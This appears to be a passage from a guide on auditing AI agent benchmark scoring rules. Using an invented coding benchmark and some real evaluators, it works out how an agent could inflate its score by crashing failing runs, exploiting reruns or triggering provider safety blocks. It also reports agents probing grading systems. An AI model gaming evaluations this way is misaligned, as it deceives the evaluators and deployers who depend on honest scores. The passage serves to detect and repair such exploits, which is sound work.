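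The designer should rebuild the rule if a theorem shows that no version of the provision can work, as with the provision for places left vacant when a team qualifies from two round-robin tournaments. Rebuilding also makes sense when the exploit follows from what the rule measures. A boat that earns points for hitting targets will keep finding ways to hit them, and blocking one lagoon still leaves it the rest of the course to do so. Rewarding progress and completion instead changes what the agent tries to maximise.

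Often the evidence is less clear, and repeated searches can show whether more patches are likely to help. Suppose an auditor spends the same effort after each round of patches and finds 12, 5, 1 and then 0 new exploits. Patching is probably working, provided that the search still finds planted flaws. If the counts are 12, 11 and 13, or if the new exploits use the same mechanism as the old ones, more patches are unlikely to help.

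Either kind of repair needs a new audit. The auditor can keep the old list of worse behaviour and every exploit found so far, run them all against the new rule, and add pairs for whatever the repair introduced. For the NBA, the new pairs would include finishing 11th instead of 10th. For a scoring rule that allows abstention, they would include answering nothing instead of answering most questions correctly. The auditor then has to repeat the search and train new copies of the agent, because an agent trained under the old rule may never try the behaviour the new rule rewards. Several copies are necessary because, in the Qwen3-4B experiment, the same safeguard could hold in two runs and fail in the third.

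A rebuilt rule needs more testing than a patched one because nobody has seen how agents behave under it and its scores can't be compared directly with earlier results. If the flaw is rare and the gain small, leaving the rule alone and monitoring it may be better than either repair. UEFA could almost eliminate one such flaw by barring a few pairings in the draw, without changing the qualification rules.

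## A complete audit of one agent scoring rule

The scoring rule in this audit is invented, but real evaluators use similar provisions. A coding agent gets one attempt at each of 100 programming tasks. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment where the agent can install software and run programs, and hidden tests then check whether it solved the task. The agent's score is the number of tasks it passed divided by the number counted, which excludes any task whose run ended in an infrastructure error. The harness, the program that starts the agent and collects its results, records an infrastructure error whenever a run ends without a test result.

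The error clause has a good purpose, since an agent shouldn't lose marks because a server lost power. But the harness checks only how a run ended, not who caused the error.

### What must never pay

The auditor starts with a short order of worse behaviour:

| Worse | Better |
|---|---|
| Crash the run after failing to solve the task | Hand in the failed attempt |
| Crash the run at the start | Try the task and fail |
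| Crash the run | Pass |
| Hand in a failed attempt | Pass |

Crashing is worse than failing honestly because it hides the failure and leaves the developer nothing to learn from. The audit tests whether replacing one run with a worse one, while the other 99 stay the same, ever raises the score, which it should not.

### Finding the flaw

The clause about errors makes what is discarded depend on results, which is a structural warning sign. As with Bulgaria in Luxembourg, the problem arises when a participant can change what gets counted.

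Suppose the agent passes 60 tasks and fails 40, so it scores 60 percent. If it turns 20 of the failures into errors, its score rises to 60/80, or 75 percent, even though it has solved no more tasks and has behaved worse on 20.

Leaving a task out has the same effect as scoring it at the average of the remaining tasks. Here the 20 missing tasks count as 0.75 each, which adds 15 to the 60 points earned and gives 75 out of 100. An agent therefore gains by voiding any task on which it expects to score below that average.

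To derive the condition exactly, let S be the number of passes on the other counted tasks, N the number of those tasks, and p the agent's chance of passing the task in question. Finishing the task gives an expected score of (S + p)/(N + 1), and voiding it gives S/N. Voiding pays if

S/N > (S + p)/(N + 1).

Multiplying out gives SN + S > SN + Np, which simplifies to p < S/N. The agent benefits from voiding a task whenever its chance of passing that task is below its current pass rate.

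The threshold rises as the agent voids more tasks. Suppose an agent always passes 30 tasks, passes another 30 half of the time and never passes the other 40. Its expected score is 45 percent, so at first it has no reason to void the tasks it passes half of the time. Once it has voided the 40 it never passes, its expected score is 45/60, or 75 percent, and the tasks it passes half of the time now lower that score. Voiding those as well leaves 30 passes out of 30.

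A complete search is easy here because the score depends only on how many runs end in a pass, a failure or an error. There are 5,151 ways to divide 100 runs among these outcomes. In 4,950 of them, an agent could raise its score by turning one failure into an error. The exceptions are the results with no passes or no failures. The search also finds a bug in the rule, which doesn't define a score when every run ends in an error, because the score is then 0/0.

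### How much the flaw is worth

Suppose that three in 100 pilot runs end in an error, before anyone optimises for the score. If these errors occur at random, they don't change the expected score. If all three occur on tasks the agent would have failed, its score rises from 60 percent to 60/97, or 61.9 percent.

Nobody would notice a difference that small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at a standard set of coding tasks and found that an agent's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. A 15-point gain is well above that range.

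Training can amplify a rare exploit, and the earlier formula for training with a drift penalty gives a first estimate of how much. Suppose the agent crashes one in every thousand runs that it would otherwise fail, and a developer trains it on this score. Each crash is worth about 0.6, because the evaluator in effect gives the missing run the average score. With β at 0.1, the odds of a crash rise by a factor of exp(6), or about 400, so the agent crashes about 29 percent of its failing runs. With β at 0.05, it crashes more than 99 percent of them. Both figures are slightly low, because every crash raises the average and makes the next crash worth more.

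| Behaviour of the agent that can pass 60 tasks | Failures turned into errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 60% |
| Ordinary errors, all on tasks it would have failed | 3 | 61.9% |
| Trained on the score, β = 0.1 | About 12 | 68% |
| Crashes half of its failing runs | 20 | 75% |
| Crashes all of its failing runs | 40 | 100% |

The agent doesn't need to recognise its failures perfectly. If it crashes 20 of its 40 failing runs and, by mistake, 3 of its 60 passing ones, it still scores 57/77, or 74 percent. Coding agents usually test their own work, so they often have good evidence of whether they have failed.

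The auditor can compare a finished model's crash rates under two descriptions of the scoring, one in which errors don't count and one in which they score zero.

### Partners and past runs

The rule scores each agent alone, so no other entrant can help it by losing. But containers on one machine may share memory or disk space, and one entry could then help another from the same developer by crashing its failing runs. The auditor has to check that the containers are isolated. A developer that evaluates its own agent could also help it, because the developer gains from interpreting "infrastructure error" broadly.

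The auditor should check the record of past runs to see which tasks ended in errors. Suppose other agents pass 60 percent of all the tasks but only 20 percent of those on which this agent's runs ended in errors. Random faults would rarely produce such a gap. But hard tasks also tend to run longer and use more memory, which can cause errors, so the gap is a reason to read the logs rather than proof of manipulation.

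### Running errored tasks again

An obvious repair is to rerun a task that ends in an error, up to twice, and count a third error as a failure, so that all 100 tasks count. The original exploit no longer works, because an agent that crashes a task it can never solve still ends up failing it. An auditor who retested only the case with 60 passes and 40 failures would approve the repair.

The flaw has moved to tasks the agent sometimes solves. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance on each attempt and can turn any failure into an error. It then gets up to three attempts, and its chance of passing is

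0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875.

It scores 87.5 percent and finishes above an honest agent that solves 80 percent of the tasks. In general, a chance of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)³:

| Chance of passing per attempt | Chance with two reruns | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 17.1 |
| 42% | 80.5% | 38.5 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 |
| 80% | 99.2% | 19.2 |

An agent with a 50 percent chance of success per run still scores 78 percent if it recognises only 80 percent of its failures. The problem is worse if the evaluator excludes tasks that end in three errors instead of counting them as failures. An agent that crashes every failing run then never records a failure and scores 100 percent.

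Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can be set to retry runs that end in errors. The institute's *Handling Errors* warns that some inputs could have a better chance of success because a bug in the agent causes them to be "re-rolled" more often. It recommends checking afterwards whether the retried runs have significantly different results. That check would expose the agent in the example, which would pass every task it completed without a rerun and 75 percent of the tasks it reran.

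The same problem can arise in training. A reinforcement learning tool from Thinking Machines replaces any run that crashes or times out with a new one in a fresh environment, up to three times by default. If a run keeps crashing past that limit, the tool cancels the remaining runs and reports the error. An agent that crashes only some of its failing runs would therefore have the crashed runs replaced instead of penalised.

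In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team never gives its co-work model a reward of zero for a failure of the sandbox, environment or grader. This avoids punishing the model for faults it didn't cause, but it is safe only if the model can't cause such faults.

### Excusing only faults logged outside the agent's reach

Another repair separates faults by their cause and fixes the list of tasks in advance:

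1. Before any ranked agent starts, the evaluator runs a known solution to each task, removes the tasks that don't work and publishes the final list, much as Mechanism B fixes the discarded matches in advance.
2. Every task on the list counts. If the agent crashes its container or runs out of time, the tests grade whatever it left behind. A run that they can't grade scores zero.
3. The evaluator excuses a run only if monitoring software outside the container has logged a fault from a short published list, such as a power failure or an outage at the company that serves the model.
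4. The evaluator replaces each excused run once and uses the new result whatever it is, even if the original run passed.

The last provision prevents a small bias. If faults affected 3 percent of runs and the evaluator replaced only the affected runs that had failed, an agent with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt would gain 0.75 percentage points on average.

The auditor now has to start again. Scripts that cause errors in different ways are a quick test, and under the three versions of the rule they should give these results on a task the agent is failing:

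| What the agent does | Original rule | Two reruns | Logged faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands in its failed attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses up the container's memory | Not counted | New attempt | 0 |
| Leaves a program running that deletes the test results | Not counted | New attempt | 0 |
| Waits for the time limit | Not counted | New attempt | Tests grade what it left |
| Floods the model's provider with requests until the connection fails | Not counted | New attempt | New attempt |

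The last row shows a remaining loophole. The log is outside the container, but the agent can still cause an event that appears in it. If it can do this for a share e of its failures, its chance of passing rises from p to p + (1 − p) × e × p. If p is 50 percent, the chance rises to 52.5 percent when e is 10 percent and to 75 percent when e is 100 percent.

The auditor can narrow the loophole by requiring evidence that an outage also affected other users. The auditor can also require the evaluator to withhold the score and investigate if more than three runs need replacing. Three replacements out of 100 runs can add at most three points to the score.

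With that change, the complete search finds no case in which turning a failure into an error raises the score. Every case is a tie, because a crash and an honest failure both score zero. The evaluator should therefore publish each agent's crash rate beside its score.

The repair lowers honest agents' scores when the monitoring software misses a fault that ruins a run. If this happens in 1 percent of runs, an agent that would have scored 60 percent scores 59.4 percent. Agents that take longer on each task probably lose more runs to these faults.

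The task list also has to stay fixed once the results are in. Otherwise, a developer could remove ten tasks its agent fails and raise the score from 60 percent (60/100) to 66.7 percent (60/90).

### What real evaluators do

Some evaluators still leave out runs or whole tasks. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a model had passed 70 percent of the 477, its score on all 500 would have been between 66.8 and 71.4 percent, depending on how many of the missing 23 it passed. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, and any evaluator that leaves out tasks can publish such a range.

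The range can be much wider. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied why agents fail on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, after removing infrastructure errors, which made up about 27 percent of the attempts. If an agent passed 60 percent of the remaining attempts, its pass rate over all attempts could be anywhere from 44 to 71 percent. The removed errors included failed logins, which had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, and sandbox crashes, which an agent might cause.

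Buchanan and colleagues kept the attempts that timed out and graded the work the agent had left. More than half of all failed attempts had timed out, so excluding timeouts would have removed most of the failures from the results. Of the attempts that timed out, 11.8 percent passed, so an evaluator who automatically scores timeouts as zero would reject some correct work.

*SpecPath* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, discards runs under narrower conditions than the invented rule does. If the agent times out or its program exits with an error, the run counts as a failure. If the model provider's service or the test software fails, the benchmark discards the run, and it reports how many runs it discarded for these reasons. This is safe as long as the software identifies the cause correctly.

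At the strict end, *PAST-Bench* (2026) gives zero to any attempt that crashes or times out and never reruns it. An agent therefore gains nothing by crashing, but broken tasks can also count as failures. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) also kept every error in the total, and the tests for the same five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out in every condition, even with the limit raised to an hour. Running a known solution first would probably have identified those tasks before any agent lost points on them.

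Evaluators who allow reruns need to specify which errors qualify. *Async-RBench* (2026) allows reruns only for documented infrastructure faults and uses one valid result for each planned run, never the best of several. But it doesn't count missing results as zero, so a run with an unresolved fault is still discarded. The benchmark reports how many runs each incomplete average includes.

Harbor's *Configs* describes the settings of a harness that many Terminal-Bench evaluations use. Retries are off by default. If an evaluator turns them on, the default settings retry a run after any error except an agent timeout, a missing score file or a safety refusal. An agent that found a different way to crash would get another attempt. Harbor also lets the evaluator retry only listed errors, which is safer because an unforeseen error then doesn't give the agent another attempt.

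Three evaluators use rules close to the repaired version of the invented rule. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repairing computer systems and gives them full administrator rights. If a fault occurs before the agent starts, the run is retried without a score. Once the agent starts, everything counts, so that "an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". An agent that leaves the system too damaged to test scores zero.

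Timing is easier to establish than cause, so this rule is simpler to audit than one that relies on a fault log. But an agent can lose marks for a network failure halfway through its run. Gao and colleagues also found good reason to keep logs and tests out of agents' reach, since 22 of the 27 commands that their review flagged as risky were attempts to look into the grading system.

In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and score each agent on the average share of running time it saves. If the infrastructure or the connection to the model fails, they substitute a run designated in advance and use its result whatever it is. Running out of memory or time counts as the agent's failure. They also removed three tasks that no program could have scored on, so the removal didn't depend on any agent's results.

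Interruptions by the provider's safety system were harder to classify. The system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks because it flagged the work as related to cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as zero, which gave the agent a score of 59.4 percent. Excluding them would have raised the score to 65.6 percent. Using a related model's results instead, as happens when a provider switches models, would have raised it to 65.2 percent. The agent ranked second out of 16 under all three methods, but a six-point difference could easily change the order of agents with closer scores.

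Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* treats such interruptions differently. In the version introduced in November 2026, errors, timeouts and blocked attempts score zero. If the provider's safety system blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times before scoring it zero, but it does not rerun an attempt that the model itself ended by refusing.

The ten reruns should get the same test as the two in the invented rule. If an agent had a 50 percent chance of passing each attempt and could trigger the provider's safety system whenever it was failing, it would get up to 11 attempts and pass 99.95 percent of the time. There is no evidence that any agent has done this, and triggering the system on purpose may be difficult. But the published rate of safety refusals doesn't include attempts that a rerun replaced, so it wouldn't reveal the exploit. Publishing the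 number of reruns for each agent would help detect it.

| Evaluator | The agent breaks its own run | A fault the agent didn't cause | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rule, original version | Not counted | Not counted | Almost every failure is worth voiding |
| Gao and colleagues | Graded, or zero if the tests can't run | Retried only before the agent starts | Honest agents may lose marks for later faults |
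| Liu and colleagues | Scored as a failure | Replaced once a run fixed in advance is complete | Whether an agent can cause a fault that looks external |
| Artificial Analysis | Zero | Up to ten reruns after a provider's safety block | Whether an agent can trigger the block |

### The audit record

The auditor should write up the result on one page and attach the scripts and logs. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) is a good model for the list of reruns. It records every rerun beside the run it replaced and reports the number of reruns for each agent configuration, so a reader can see whether one agent needed far more reruns than the others.

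Three people should sign the record before anyone uses the score to decide whether to deploy an agent. The engineer who runs the test machines can confirm that agents can't write to the fault log. An auditor with no stake in the ranking can confirm the findings by repeating the tests. The person responsible for the deployment decision has to accept the remaining risks. The agent's developer can comment on the record but shouldn't be one of the three.

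| Audit record | Invented coding benchmark, 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Rule under audit | Tasks passed divided by tasks counted, leaving out runs that end in an infrastructure error |
| What must never pay | Crashing a run instead of failing honestly, with all other runs fixed |
| What the auditor tested | All 5,151 combinations of passes, failures and errors; four ways of causing an error; reruns at different chances of success |
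| What the auditor found | Original rule: 20 crashes raise a score from 60% to 75%, and crashing pays in 4,950 combinations. Two reruns: a 50% chance per attempt becomes 87.5%. |
| What the evaluator changed | Fixed the task list before the run; counted every listed task; excused only listed faults logged outside the container; allowed one replacement, whose result stands; set a limit of three replacements before an investigation |
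| Result of the second audit | Crashing never raises the score in the complete search, but it ties with honest failure |
| What remains | An agent may be able to cause an outage that looks external, worth at most three points; honest agents lose marks for faults the log misses |
| Still to do before sign-off | Compare crash rates under the two descriptions of the scoring; train a copy of the agent to exploit the repaired rule; test the isolation of the containers |
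| What to publish with the score | Task list, crash rate, and every replaced run beside its replacement |
| When to repeat the audit | After any change to the harness, the task list or the list of excused faults, and before testing a much stronger agent |
| Sign-off | Engineer responsible for the test machines; independent auditor; person responsible for the deployment decision |
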